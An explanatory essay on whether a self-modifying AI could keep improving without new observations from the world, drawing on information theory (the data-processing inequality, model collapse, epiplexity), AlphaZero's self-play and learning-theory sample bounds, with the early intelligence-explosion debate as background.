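# Does a self-modifying AI still need new data from the world?

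## What the question asks, and the terms it needs

A self-modifying AI is a system that changes how it learns as well as what it has learned. An ordinary model improves when engineers give it more data or write better training software. A self-modifying one would do some of that engineering itself. It might rewrite its training code, choose or produce its own training data, or change its training objective. *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*, an article in the AI publication Transformer, describes how AI systems already help to develop their successors. Some researchers expect this help to grow into a loop in which each system builds a better one. If the loop sped up with little or no added hardware, they would call it a software intelligence explosion.

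A possible weak point in the loop is that a learner needs something to learn from, and a system does not learn anything about cells, prices or the weather by rewriting its own code. Tom Davidson of the research organisation Forethought expects this to cause a modest delay, while Tom Reed, formerly of the research group GovAI, expects a longer one. The two camps sometimes misunderstand each other because words like "data" and "need" have several meanings.

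### How a model learns

A language model is a very long list of numbers, called parameters or weights, and a method for using them to turn text into predictions. Before training, the numbers are random and the predictions are useless. The learning rule is the procedure that changes the model by using data to adjust these numbers.

The first stage, pre-training, uses an enormous body of text, most of it by human writers. The model receives the start of a passage and assigns a probability to every possible next word (strictly, to every next token, which may be a piece of a word). The learning rule then looks up the word that really came next and computes a penalty, the loss. The usual loss is −log₂ *p*, where *p* is the probability that the model gave to the true word. A model that gave it one chance in four pays 2 bits, a model that gave it one in two pays 1 bit, and a model that was certain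 of it pays nothing. For each parameter the rule works out which small change would lower the loss, and takes a short step in that direction:

θ_new = θ − η ∇L(θ)

Here θ stands for all the parameters, L for the loss, ∇L for the list of slopes (how steeply the loss rises as each parameter rises) and η for the size of the step. After training on trillions of words, the model has learned grammar, many facts and some ability to reason, because all of these help to predict text. The correction at each step comes from the text, which records what somebody wrote.

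Reinforcement learning usually comes afterwards. The model produces a whole answer, or a series of actions, and receives a score. The learning rule then makes high-scoring attempts more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. This requires a way to score attempts, but nobody has to supply the right answer. Much of this training happens in reinforcement learning environments, which are simulated tasks where a model can act and receive a score. Transformer compares them to video games, which a model can play potentially billions of times, faster than any task in the physical world allows.

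The score can come from a verifier, a procedure that judges an answer independently of the model that gave it. Proof checkers and software tests are examples. Checking an answer is often easier than finding it, so developers use verifiers to filter training data. A model can write many mathematics problems with answers, a verifier can discard those with wrong answers, and the rest can train the next model. Such material is synthetic data, meaning training data that a program or a model produced, rather than a recording of people or of the world. A closed loop has no independent check. The model in training writes all the answers, marks them itself, and trains on those it marked highly.

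Here, outside data means observations or feedback that a system could not have computed from what it already has. This distinction is different from the one between human and synthetic data. A verified mathematics problem is synthetic, but it is not outside data for a system that has the axioms and the checker, because that system could have derived it with enough computing power. When companies train a small model on the output of a large one, that output is outside data for the small model, even though nobody has learned anything new about the world. A system that trains against a proof checker is not in a closed loop, but it may run for a long time without a new observation.

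### What a rewrite can change

A self-modifying AI could most obviously change its weights, since ordinary training already does. It could also change its training data, by removing poor text, rewriting unclear text or generating new examples. It could change its training code, which includes the learning rule, the step size and the network architecture. And it could change its objective, so that training rewards something different.

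Of these, the training code affects the need for data most directly, because a better learning rule can raise sample efficiency, which is how much a learner gains from a given amount of data. Davidson, in Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026), distinguishes a trained network from the algorithm that trained it. A network trained on chess plays Go badly, but the learning algorithm behind AlphaZero, Google DeepMind's game-playing program, mastered both games. An improved learning rule might therefore help in subjects the system has never encountered, though the system would still need data from those subjects.

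What a rewrite cannot change is the facts. Suppose a system predicts that a certain compound lowers blood pressure. It can edit its objective so that this prediction earns full marks, and it can generate a million synthetic patient records in which the prediction comes true. The compound will go on doing whatever it did before. The records hold the system's present beliefs about the compound, spelled out at length, and if the beliefs are wrong then so are the records. (Spelling them out may still be worthwhile. A system can hold evidence whose consequences it has not yet worked out, and longer thought might show that its belief about the compound conflicts with something else it knows.)

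### Needing data, and waiting for it

Whether a self-modifying system needs any outside data is a separate question from whether that need determines how fast it improves. Answering yes to the first tells us very little about the second.

Suppose that learning some fact takes *n* observations, that the system can make *m* of them at once, and that each takes a time *t*. The wait is then roughly (*n*/*m*) × *t*, and never less than *t*. A better learning rule lowers *n*, and money spent on sensors, laboratories or volunteers raises *m*, but neither changes *t*, which depends on what is being observed. With 10,000 observations, made 100 at a time and each lasting a day, the wait is 100 days, and a learning rule a hundred times as efficient cuts it to one. If each observation lasts five years, the same improvement cuts the wait from 500 years to five, which is the minimum. When the design of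 each experiment depends on the result of the last, the experiments have to run in sequence, and *k* rounds take at least *k* × *t*, however many laboratories take part.

A data bottleneck exists when learning is limited by the quantity, quality or coverage of data rather than by computing power or ideas. A system may therefore depend completely on outside data and still spend most of its time waiting for computation. Many problems that require no observation are also slow to solve.

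### Quantity, quality and coverage

Data can fall short in more than one way. Forethought uses a division into three that Davidson credits to Herbie Bradley.

- **Quantity.** The developer needs more data of a kind already in hand, such as more coding environments at the same level of difficulty.
- **Quality.** The developer needs data that teach the same skills at a higher standard, such as step-by-step expert solutions to hard mathematics problems.
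- **Coverage.** The developer needs data on knowledge or skills that the existing collection lacks altogether. A collection of finished financial spreadsheets, for instance, does not show how an analyst builds one.

Separating quantity, quality and coverage is useful because the remedies differ. Greater sample efficiency makes a shortage of quantity less serious. Filtering out bad text can raise average quality, even though it leaves less data. Coverage is often where a system most needs data from the world, since no amount of filtering will turn a library of novels into instructions for a particular factory machine. But a coverage bottleneck does not always require outside data, because a system can fill some gaps itself. Davidson gives the example of a machine learning technique that an AI has just invented. Existing data don't cover it because no human has written about it. The AI could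 write the missing examples, though Davidson thinks this would take resources.

### Chess, drugs and customers

How much a system can work out alone depends heavily on the subject.

A program can learn to find strong chess moves without any data beyond the rules. The rules determine which moves are legal and who has won, so the program can play games against itself, score them and train on the results, a method known as self-play. According to Transformer, AlphaZero mastered chess this way in four hours of training. Solving the game completely would take an enormous but finite calculation, and progress is limited by computing power. The exception is a player who wants to beat one particular opponent, who needs data from the world because the rules of chess do not imply that opponent's bad habits.

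For a new drug, a system could compute which molecules might bind to the target protein, what dose to try first, how to design a trial that needs fewer patients, and what thousands of published papers imply when read together. But it has to observe whether patients recover and what else happens to them, because nobody has a model of the human body complete enough to calculate the answer. A trial checks the prediction independently, much as a proof checker checks a proof, though its result is an observation and can come no faster than the disease progresses. Transformer gives the extreme example of an AI that might have to wait 60 years to learn which medicines slow ageing.

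Predicting what customers will buy poses a different problem. A system could forecast demand from past sales and compare thousands of prices or advertisements in simulation, but its simulated shoppers would only reflect what the model already predicts. Finding out what people will actually buy requires putting the product on sale. This can be quick and cheap, since an online shop may show two prices to thousands of visitors and find out by evening which sold better. But the result goes out of date as rivals cut their prices, fashions change, and a successful product alters what people want next. Even a system with a superb learning rule would need a continuing supply of new observations, whereas a well-run drug trial may settle its question for decades.

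### Where the dispute began

The argument for runaway self-improvement is more than sixty years old. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, the statistician I. J. Good (1965) defined such a machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. Vernor Vinge's essay *Technological Singularity* later quoted the passage at length. Good completed a first draft in April 1963, but he had already predicted an "explosion" in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (1959). He expected it to come once machines could design better machines, which would then take over every problem of science and technology. Good (1962) added that medicine would make giant strides. That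 prediction is harder to support, because finding out whether a treatment works is not a purely intellectual activity, even if designing a machine is.

In *Thinkism*, Kelly (2008), a technology writer, criticized what he called "thinkism", the belief that sufficiently clever thought can solve problems by itself. He argued that nobody could discover how cells age just by reading and thinking about the existing literature, because the necessary data do not exist yet and experiments on living things take time. In his view, even physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would learn nothing new about subatomic particles without a collider. Simulations could run faster than life, but somebody would still have to test them against real cells, at the pace the cells live. Kelly accepted that a superhuman AI would accelerate science, but not that results would come in days. His examples are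 strong for biology and physics, but much weaker for a machine that works on machine learning, where the experiments run on computers and the object of study is software.

Two users of the online forum LessWrong argued the two positions in the comments on *The Curve of Capability*, a post from November 2011 or earlier. In the post, rwallace argued that each further gain in capability takes a doubling of resources, and pointed out that computers already help to design the next generation of computers without any explosion in capability. JGWeissman replied that this was only weak self-improvement, because the bottleneck (the human engineers, for instance) lay outside the part that was improving. In response, rwallace said there would always be such a bottleneck, since "the ultimate source of information is feedback from the real world".

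JGWeissman did not deny this limit, but argued that an AI could overtake humanity before reaching it, because people make observations far more slowly than physics permits and fail to draw all the conclusions that their existing data support. On this view, an AI would need new data, but that need does not yet limit progress. rwallace, the post's author, replied that developers are already at the limit, since they would be using less data and more computation if that improved performance. This fairly describes a developer who has balanced the costs of data and computation using current methods. It does not establish where the balance would settle after a large improvement in the learning rule, which is the case JGWeissman had in mind. rwallace conceded that better algorithms would reduce the data required for a given performance, but maintained that the reduction would be gradual and would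 never go below some lower bound, which he or she did not estimate.

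## Information theory: what a system can gain without new observations

In the LessWrong dispute, rwallace asserted that any algorithm would need some minimum amount of data, but never estimated that minimum. Information theory, which Claude Shannon founded in 1948, makes the claim precise. Under one of its basic theorems, the evidence a system holds about a fact limits what it can know about that fact, however long it thinks. Everyone in this debate accepts the theorem, but they disagree about how much it matters to a machine with limited computing power, which may still have much to learn from the evidence it already holds.

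### The data-processing inequality

Let X be something unknown, such as which of several drugs works. The entropy of X, written H(X), measures the uncertainty in bits. It is the average of log₂(1/*p*) over the possible values of X, where *p* is the probability of each value, so a fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit and a settled question has an entropy of 0. Now let D be some data. The uncertainty that remains, on average, after someone has seen D is H(X | D), and the reduction is the mutual information:

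I(X; D) = H(X) − H(X | D)

Let Z be anything that a system computes from D, such as a trained model, a theory or a million synthetic examples. Z may also depend on random numbers, provided these have nothing to do with X. Anyone who already has D then learns nothing more about X from Z, which in symbols is I(X; Z | D) = 0. The proof counts the information in D and Z together, first starting from D and then starting from Z:

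I(X; D, Z) = I(X; D) + I(X; Z | D)

I(X; D, Z) = I(X; Z) + I(X; D | Z)

The last term of the first line is zero, so D and Z together hold exactly I(X; D). Putting this into the second line and rearranging gives

I(X; Z) = I(X; D) − I(X; D | Z) ≤ I(X; D)

because mutual information is never negative. This is the data-processing inequality. The subtracted term, I(X; D | Z), is whatever information about X the processing lost.

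Suppose one of two drugs works and nobody has a reason to favour either. X, the identity of the working drug, then has an entropy of 1 bit. A trial points to the right drug 90% of the time. The uncertainty left after it is 0.1 × log₂(1/0.1) + 0.9 × log₂(1/0.9) = 0.469 bits, so the trial has supplied 0.531 bits. However long a system reasons about this result, it will still have at most 0.531 bits about X.

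If the system trains a successor on its answer, and the successor picks up the wrong answer 10% of the time, the successor is right when both steps went right or both went wrong. That happens with probability 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, which leaves it with 0.320 bits. A third generation with the same copying error has 0.198. But if the original system obtains a second, independent trial result that is also right 90% of the time, its information rises from 0.531 to 0.742 bits. (Oddly, its best guess is still right only 90% of the time, because when the trials disagree it has to toss a coin. It gains by knowing when to trust the guess, since two trials that agree are right almost 99% of the time.)

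The same accounting gives a minimum number of observations. To identify the one working compound among 1,024 equally likely ones, a system needs log₂ 1,024 = 10 bits. If each test returns a yes or no that is right 90% of the time, it supplies at most 0.531 bits, so the system needs at least 19 tests, whatever learning rule it uses. But the minimum depends on the information the system already has. If a careful reading of old papers rules out all but eight of the compounds, the system needs only 3 bits, and the minimum falls to six tests.

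### Training a model on its own output

Li, Sun and Deng (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Criterion for Efficient Data Synthesis*, apply the inequality to self-training. Here X stands for whatever makes answers right or wrong in the task, and Z_t is the model at step *t*. The model writes synthetic data, and the next model trains on them. Everything that comes after Z_t depends only on Z_t and on random numbers, so

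I(X; Z_{t+1}) ≤ I(X; Z_t)

Repeating the step any number of times cannot raise the total. The bound rises only when the loop includes an external signal S, such as an experimental result or a fixed set of marking criteria:

I(X; Z_{t+1}) ≤ I(X; Z_t) + I(X; S | Z_t)

In the drug example, S is the second trial and the extra term is 0.211 bits. Li and colleagues call a training pipeline information-open if the signal S carries information about X beyond what the data D already contain, that is, if I(X; S | D) > 0. Otherwise the pipeline is information-closed. This criterion doesn't depend on the share of synthetic text, so a pipeline could train only on synthetic text and still be open, provided that something independent of the model decides which texts to keep.

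The signal also has to stay independent. Li and colleagues trained a judge model to decide whether replies met a user's requirements. In one version, the judge had to infer the requirements itself, and each round of training used its own earlier judgements. It accepted fewer replies every round until it rejected nearly everything, although the replies had not changed.

Li and colleagues call collapse the predicted outcome of a closed loop, but the inequality alone does not establish this, because a loop that stayed the same would also satisfy it. Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026), in *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*, distinguish staying the same from declining. If a successor trains on unlimited samples from a model, its average loss is lowest when it matches the model exactly, so the ideal result is a copy. Decline comes from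 finite samples. Suppose that each generation draws N items from the last and adopts their frequencies as its own. Rare items are sometimes missing from the sample, and once lost they never return. On average, diversity (the chance that two random draws differ) is multiplied by 1 − 1/N each generation. With N = 100 it halves in about 69 generations, and with N = 1,000,000 in about 693,000. Zenil and colleagues present this as a narrow result about resampling, and it does not describe neural networks in general. Experiments on model collapse have found decline under some ways of mixing old and new data and stability under others.

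### Letting the system rewrite its learning rule

In these arguments the learning rule is the same in every generation. A self-modifying AI changes its learning rule, but no rule, however clever, would escape the bound. Li and colleagues do not cover this case, so the following step is an inference from their argument.

Let W_t be everything the system holds at step *t*: its weights, its training code, its stored data and its notes. The system produces its next state by running its present code on its present contents, perhaps with some random numbers. W_{t+1} is therefore a function of W_t and chance, and the same proof gives

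I(X; W_{t+1}) ≤ I(X; W_t)

The proof holds for any function, including one that rewrites the code for the next step. However good the new learning rule is, the system computed it from W_t, so it contains no information about X that W_t lacked. If engineers built knowledge of X into the first version of the code, that knowledge counts as part of W_0.

The bound applies to the whole state, however, so the weights alone can still gain information. In the drug example, the successor had 0.320 bits in its weights. If the trial record is still on disk, a better learning rule can recover the full 0.531 bits from it. How much a real system could gain by rereading its archive depends on how much information its present learning rule wastes. A rewrite may also lead the system to order a trial or install a sensor. The result would be an external signal, so the higher bound would apply.

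### How small a share of outside data can be enough

The inequality establishes that some outside data are necessary for new facts, but not that they must make up a large part of the training data. Zenil and colleagues study this with a simple model. Let P be the true distribution of whatever the system is trying to learn, and Q_t the system's version of it. In each generation a share α_t of the update comes from the world and the rest from the system itself:

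Q_{t+1} = α_t P + (1 − α_t) Q_t

Subtracting P from both sides shows that each generation multiplies the error by 1 − α_t. After *t* generations the initial error has shrunk by the product

β_t = (1 − α_0)(1 − α_1) ⋯ (1 − α_{t−1})

Suppose the outside share runs 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on. The product is then 1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4 × ⋯, and each numerator cancels the denominator before it, leaving 1/(*t* + 1). The error falls to a tenth of its initial size after 9 generations and a hundredth after 99, and it goes to zero even though the outside share does too. This schedule is equivalent to keeping a running average in which the system's first guess counts as one entry, so the weight of that guess shrinks as new entries are added.

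If the share runs 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, it shrinks too quickly to eliminate the error. The fraction of the original error that remains is 3/4 × 8/9 × 15/16 × ⋯, which is 0.55 after 9 generations and 0.505 after 99, and never falls below one half. The error approaches zero only if the shares add up to an unlimited total, as they do in the first series. Here they add up to only about 0.64.

A vanishing share of outside data can therefore be enough, but that doesn't mean a vanishing amount. When each generation trains on a finite sample of N_t items, the outside data also have to outweigh the sampling noise. Zenil and colleagues give a sufficient condition for this, which is that N_t × α_t, roughly the number of outside items per generation, grows without limit. In their example, the first generation trains on 4 items, about 2 of them from outside. When the outside share has fallen to 1%,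 each generation trains on 10,000 items, about 100 of them from outside. Zenil and colleagues also assume that P never changes. That may be reasonable if P represents the laws of chemistry, but if P represented customers' tastes and kept changing, a system with a vanishing share of outside data would fall further and further behind.

### The reply from limited computing power

Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, accept these theorems but argue that they are a poor guide to machine learning because they assume an observer with unlimited computing power. Such an observer would see every consequence of its data at once, so it could never learn anything by calculating. Real learners can learn this way. Mathematicians discover theorems by reasoning from axioms, and synthetic data often improve models, even though neither creates information by Shannon's measure.

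A pseudorandom generator, a short program that stretches a random seed into a much longer string of bits, illustrates the gap. If it turns a 256-bit seed into a million bits, the entropy of the output is still 256 bits, because the seed determines everything. But no practical program without the seed can predict the next bit noticeably better than by guessing. For an observer limited to such programs, Finzi and colleagues prove that the output has close to the maximum possible entropy. The proof assumes the generator is secure, which cryptographers widely believe of some generators but have not proved. In that case, a deterministic calculation has produced something new to this observer, though the output is useless noise.

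To separate noise from useful structure, Finzi and colleagues fix a time limit T. They consider every program P that can assign a probability to any possible dataset, and draw samples, within that limit. Each program provides a way of writing down the data X in two parts. The first part is the program itself, which takes |P| bits. The second is the data encoded with the program's predictions, which takes log₂(1/P(X)) bits, fewer when the predictions are good. Let P\* be the program with the smallest expected total:

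P\* = the program that minimizes |P| + E[log₂(1/P(X))]

The two parts then get separate names:

- **Epiplexity**, S_T(X) = |P\*|, is the length of the best program. It measures the structure that the observer can extract from the data.
- **Time-bounded entropy**, H_T(X) = E[log₂(1/P\*(X))], is the average length of the rest. It measures what still looks random to the observer.

A long series of coin tosses has high time-bounded entropy but almost no epiplexity, because the best program for predicting it is a tiny one that gives heads and tails equal odds. The string 010101… has little of either. English prose has much of both, because a program that predicts it well has to contain grammar, facts and habits of style, and will still mispredict many words. Both quantities depend on the time limit T, so the same data can contain more learnable structure for one observer than for another.

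The theorems about epiplexity are modest so far, so the case for it rests mostly on measurements. Finzi and colleagues prove, under a standard cryptographic assumption, that the epiplexity of some data sources grows at least as fast as the logarithm of the data's length. They acknowledge that this lower bound grows far more slowly than the epiplexity they estimate for some natural data.

### Reading structure off a loss curve

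Since nobody can search through all programs, Finzi and colleagues search among neural networks. Storing every weight of a network would greatly overstate how much it has learned, so they measure the training run that produced it. Their simpler estimate compares the loss on each training item *x*_i when the model first saw it with the loss that the final model M has on the same item:

|P| ≈ Σ_i [log₂(1/P_i(*x*_i)) − log₂(1/P_M(*x*_i))]

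The estimated epiplexity is the area between the loss curve and its final level. In an invented run with four batches of a million tokens each, the loss is 5, 4, 3 and 3 bits per token. The area above the final level is 2 + 1 + 0 + 0 = 3 million bits, and the remaining 3 bits per token count as randomness. Pure noise gives a flat curve, so the area is zero. Very simple data give a curve that drops at once, so the area is small. A large area requires a long, substantial decline. To complete the estimate, the researchers vary model size and training length and keep the combination with the shortest two-part description for each computing budget.

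They do not regard this method as rigorous, because it subtracts one upper bound from another, which need not give an upper bound. A stricter method, typically 2 to 10 times slower, trains a student model on text sampled from a teacher model and counts the bits needed to send the teacher's samples to someone who already has the student. The simple estimate is usually several times larger than the strict one, but the two tend to rank datasets similarly.

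The clearest experiments use elementary cellular automata, which are rows of cells, each 0 or 1, where a cell's next state depends only on itself and its two neighbours. Three cells have eight possible patterns, and a rule assigns 0 or 1 to each pattern, so there are 2⁸ = 256 rules. Finzi and colleagues took rows of 64 cells and trained transformers, the type of network behind most language models, to predict the row 48 steps later from its starting state. For each of three rules, they tried networks from 1 to 9 layers deep and from 16 to 512 units wide, and estimated both quantities for a test set of 100 million tokens. The rules had almost equally short programs and needed the same amount of calculation to run, but their results differed greatly.

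| Rule | Behaviour | Training loss | Time-bounded entropy | Epiplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | Periodic, easy to reverse | Fell quickly to its minimum | Low | Low |
| 30 | Chaotic | Made no progress | Highest | Almost none |
| 54 | Complex, partly predictable | Kept falling slowly | Medium | High |

Under rule 54, small patterns travel along the row and collide in regular ways. A network without enough compute to simulate all 48 steps can still learn the patterns and their collisions. A self-modifying AI could therefore learn from running a simulation it already holds, if it chose the simulation well.

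A second experiment with rule 54 shows how much the result depends on the observer. Networks had to predict the row 64 steps ahead, and some had to write out intermediate rows on the way. Writing 2, 4 or 8 rows gave no advantage. Networks that wrote 16 rows, advancing four steps at a time, did worse than direct prediction at small computing budgets but suddenly did better above a certain budget. The estimated epiplexity then dropped sharply, probably because the network had learned to run the rule itself, which takes a much shorter program than a catalogue of patterns. So the patterns were a substitute for computing power. Finzi and colleagues consider this reversal unusual and expect that more computing will normally uncover more structure in natural data.

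Rearranging data can also change what a model learns from them. Finzi and colleagues trained models on chess games with either the moves or the final board placed first. Under Shannon's theory, both orders contain the same information. Working out the board from the moves is routine, but predicting the moves from the final board requires a better grasp of the position. At larger computing budgets, the board-first order gave higher epiplexity. After further training on new tasks, both kinds of model solved chess puzzles about equally well, but the board-first models were clearly better at judging which side had the better position.

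A fixed dataset yields only a limited amount of structure, however much computing power is used. Finzi and colleagues combined their estimate of epiplexity with published scaling laws, which are formulas for how loss falls as models and datasets grow. As computing power increases, the estimated epiplexity approaches a ceiling proportional to 𝒟^(1−β), where 𝒟 is the size of the dataset and β describes how quickly more data lower the loss. For language, β is about 0.285, so ten times as much text would raise the ceiling about fivefold. The formula assumes the learning rule behind those scaling laws, and a system that rewrote its rule could change β.

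### A test of epiplexity for choosing training data

If epiplexity measures something useful, choosing data with more of it should produce better models. Su, Potapczynski and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Epiplexity Guided Data Selection and Generation for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*. Two of the study's authors, Shikai Qiu and Andrew Gordon Wilson, also wrote the paper that introduced epiplexity, so the study is not independent.

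Their method, EpiSelect, repeatedly fits a curve to the loss on each source of text. It uses the curves to predict which source would add the most epiplexity, then samples more from that source. The researchers trained models on 15 billion tokens from the Common Pile, a collection of openly available text from 30 sources, and tested them on ten tasks without further training. They compared EpiSelect with sampling each source in proportion to its size and with ADO, an existing method that favours sources whose loss is falling fast.

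| Average accuracy over three runs | Proportional sampling | ADO | EpiSelect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 124 million parameters | 38.7% | 39.4% | 39.5% |
| 1.3 billion parameters | 42.2% | 42.8% | 43.3% |

For the smaller model, the difference between EpiSelect and ADO is well within the variation between runs. EpiSelect does better on the larger model by half a percentage point, with standard deviations of 0.1 and 0.2 points. This is a real but small improvement over ADO, which already used loss curves, and both models are tiny by current standards.

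Su and colleagues also applied the idea to synthetic data, in a set-up close to a closed loop. A generator and a learner both started as copies of GPT-2, an early language model. The generator wrote text, the learner trained on it, and the generator was rewarded, without a verifier, when the text raised the learner's estimated epiplexity. The learner's average score on a set of language tasks, after ordinary fine-tuning on each task, rose from 73.9 to 76.7. About four fifths of this apparent gain without outside data came from a single task, judging whether sentences are grammatical, on which the original model's scores varied widely between runs. With a generator that received no further training, the learner reached 76.0.

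Two further results agree with the data-processing inequality. First, the learner became worse at predicting real text. Its perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts each token, rose from 24.7 to 27.4 on text of the kind GPT-2 had trained on. Second, the procedure produced essentially no improvement when the researchers started from random weights. The synthetic text may have helped the learner use what GPT-2 had absorbed from human writing, which a model with random weights lacks. Earlier researchers had measured epiplexity during language-model self-play but had not proposed a way to train for more of it.

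### What AlphaZero learned from

AlphaZero is the best-known example of learning without outside data. A neural network takes a chess position and gives a probability for each move and an estimate of who will win. A search procedure uses these outputs to look ahead along promising lines, and usually finds better moves than the network would alone. The program plays both sides until the game ends. Training then adjusts the network so that its predictions are closer to the moves selected by the search and the result of the game, and the improved network guides the search in later games.

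Finzi and colleagues ask where the information in AlphaZero's finished network came from. The rules of chess fit into a few hundred bytes, and the training algorithm is also a short program, but the network has tens of millions of parameters, and producing it took thousands of hours on Google's specialized chips. By Shannon's measure, the network gained no information from training, because the rules determine the best move in every position, and an observer with the rules and unlimited computing power has no uncertainty about that move. A short program could find it by working backwards from every possible ending, assuming each side always picks its best move, but the time this takes grows exponentially with the size of the board. A machine that cannot run that program needs a large stock of knowledge about pieces, tactics and openings instead, and AlphaZero's training produced this knowledge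 by calculation.

Zenil and colleagues instead stress that the rules and the winning condition stay fixed however the network changes, so they do not count self-play as a closed loop. If the network had scored its own games, training could have reinforced its mistakes. This is compatible with the explanation from computing power, since a fixed score can keep training aimed at winning while computation supplies the knowledge of how to win.

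It is less clear how far the AlphaZero example extends. AlphaZero started with complete, exact rules and a score that never needed improving. Zenil and colleagues point out that an intelligence explosion would involve new fields and goals, for which the system might have to develop its own standards of success. The more of those standards it writes itself, the harder it becomes to tell whether it is improving or only agreeing more with itself.

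### Proof checkers, software tests and trials

Li and colleagues list verifiers such as proof checkers among the external signals that open a loop. Whether a proof checker supplies information depends on what counts as part of the system. When a company trains a language model and runs the checker as separate software, the checker's verdicts are not in the model's training data, so it seems natural to treat them as an outside signal. But for a self-modifying AI that already has the axioms and the checker's code, the verdicts are not outside data. In that case I(X; S | W) = 0, and the pipeline is closed by a strict reading of the criterion. The system may still improve enormously, which the strict criterion cannot explain.

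A system can gain without new observations because holding information is different from being able to use it. Zenil and colleagues define accessible information as the most that any procedure within a given computing budget can extract from fixed evidence. A larger budget may raise this amount, but never above the mutual information in the evidence. For example, if a list of 1,024 numbers contains a single 1 at position X, the full list determines X and so holds 10 bits about it. A learner that can inspect only 512 entries obtains 5.5 bits on average, while one that can inspect every entry obtains all 10 from the same list. A proof checker helps in the same way, by making consequences of the axioms usable.

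Other verifiers can supply new facts. A software test records what somebody wants a program to do, which the system could not always have derived. The test is outside data when the system first receives it, but running it again only reveals further consequences of information the system already has. Drug trials also provide new observations, as does timing a program on a new kind of chip if the system lacks an exact model of that chip.

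Research on AI itself relies mostly on computation rather than new observations. If a system tries a thousand learning rules on data it already has, the code, the data and the random numbers determine nearly every result. The data-processing inequality does not prevent such research, though limited computing power may. The inequality does limit what the results can reveal about tasks that the stored data do not represent. A learning rule that scores well on every stored benchmark may still do badly in a factory, and the system cannot find this out from the benchmarks alone.

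### Facts that computation cannot supply

The line between a consequence of known facts and an independent fact is less sharp in biology than in chess. Finzi and colleagues observe that if a large enough computer could simulate the processes behind natural data, synthetic data could in principle replace all of it. A drug's effect on a patient presumably follows from physics, much of which is already known. But the calculation would also need the state of that patient's body, which somebody would have to measure. Finzi and colleagues also think that simulating the world from basic physics would probably take more computing than any physically possible observer could have. When nobody can calculate a drug's effect, a trial is often a practical way to learn it.

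One of their experiments shows where computation stops helping. They took rows of 32 random cells, applied rule 30 for four steps, and trained a network to predict the result while hiding between 0 and 5 of the starting cells. The network appeared to learn to try every possible setting of the hidden cells and discard those that conflicted with the part of the result it had already seen. This procedure is more complicated than the one that generated the data, and the computing needed to learn it grew exponentially with the number of hidden cells. But the loss never fell below one bit per hidden cell. With five cells hidden, there were 32 possible starting rows, and five bits of uncertainty remained however long the training ran. Revealing one of those cells would have removed one bit and left 16 possible rows.

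## Learning theory: how far a better learning rule reduces the data needed

In the previous section's example, a system needed at least 19 tests to find the one working compound among 1,024, because each test supplied only about half a bit of information. Few problems have such a short list of candidates. Learning theory addresses the general question of how many examples a learner needs to predict well, and how far that number falls when the learner starts with better assumptions. Those assumptions are a large part of what a self-modifying AI would try to improve.

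### How many examples are enough

Suppose a learner has to answer yes-or-no questions, such as whether a given compound is toxic. A hypothesis gives an answer to every such question, and H is the set of hypotheses the learner considers, one of which is correct. The learner sees the right answers to *m* questions drawn at random and picks any hypothesis in H that matches them. The learner aims, with probability at least 1 − δ, to get at most a fraction ε of future questions wrong.

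A bad hypothesis, one that is wrong more often than ε, agrees with a single random example with probability below 1 − ε. It agrees with all *m* examples with probability below (1 − ε)^*m*, which is at most e^(−ε*m*). H contains |H| hypotheses in total, so the chance that any bad one survives is at most |H| × e^(−ε*m*). Setting this to be no more than δ and taking logarithms gives

m ≥ (ln|H| + ln(1/δ)) / ε

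If ε = δ = 0.01 and there are 2^1000 candidate hypotheses, the learner needs (693.1 + 4.6)/0.01, or about 69,800 examples. With 2^100 candidates, it needs about 7,400. A learning rule that correctly ruled out all but 2^100 of the candidates in advance would therefore save almost nine tenths of the data. Each further halving of the number of candidates saves ln 2/0.01, or about 69 examples.

These numbers are always sufficient, but fewer examples can be enough. Suppose each hypothesis is a cut-off dose above which a drug is toxic. If the learner always adopts the lowest dose it has seen cause harm as its cut-off, about 460 examples are enough, even with 2^1000 possible cut-offs. The number of hypotheses matters less than their variety, which theorists measure by the VC dimension (after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis). This is the largest number of questions for which H contains every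 possible combination of answers. For cut-offs it is 1, since no cut-off makes a low dose toxic and a higher one safe. It rises to 1,000 if H contains every combination of answers to 1,000 unrelated questions.

For the unrelated questions, no learning rule can succeed with far fewer examples than the formula gives. Suppose one question comes up 94% of the time, the other 999 share the remaining 6% equally, and coin tosses decided the right answers. After 17,000 examples, about 36% of the rare questions have still not come up, and any learner will get half of those wrong on average, which gives an expected error of 0.06 × 0.36 × 0.5 = 0.0108. If a learner met the target, its error on the rare questions would be at most 0.01 in 99% of cases and at most 0.06 in the rest, so its expected error on them would be at most 0.0105. So 17,000 examples are too few for any rule. With 100 unrelated questions,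 the same argument shows that 1,700 are too few. In general, the minimum grows in proportion to (*d* + ln(1/δ))/ε, where *d* is the VC dimension. For unrelated questions, this matches the sufficient number up to a constant factor. This minimum is one version of the lower bound that rwallace had in mind.

These numbers assume random examples, so a learner that can choose its questions may need fewer. To find a cut-off dose, it can test the middle of the range, then the middle of the remaining half, and so on. If future doses are spread evenly over the range, seven tests are enough to locate the cut-off to within 1%, compared with about 460 random examples. But choosing well helps much less when the questions are unrelated, because the learner can't infer one answer from another.

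### Where the prior knowledge comes from

A rule that starts with 2^100 hypotheses instead of 2^1000 is better only if the correct hypothesis is among the 2^100. David Wolpert's no-free-lunch theorems, from the 1990s, show that logic alone doesn't guarantee this. If a learner faces ten yes-or-no questions, there are 1,024 possible combinations of answers, which we can treat as equally likely. After the learner has seen seven answers, eight combinations remain, and each of the last three questions has the answer "yes" in four of them. Every learning rule therefore gets half of the unseen questions right on average, including a rule that always predicts the opposite of what the evidence suggests.

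Despite the theorems, some learning rules can work better than others in practice, because the actual world is not a random draw from all conceivable ones. Nearby things tend to be alike, causes tend to have regular effects, and the same physics holds everywhere. A rule that exploits these regularities can outperform other rules in almost every subject that people care about. But whether the regularities exist is a fact about the world, so a system can justify preferring one rule over another only with evidence or with assumptions that its designers built in.

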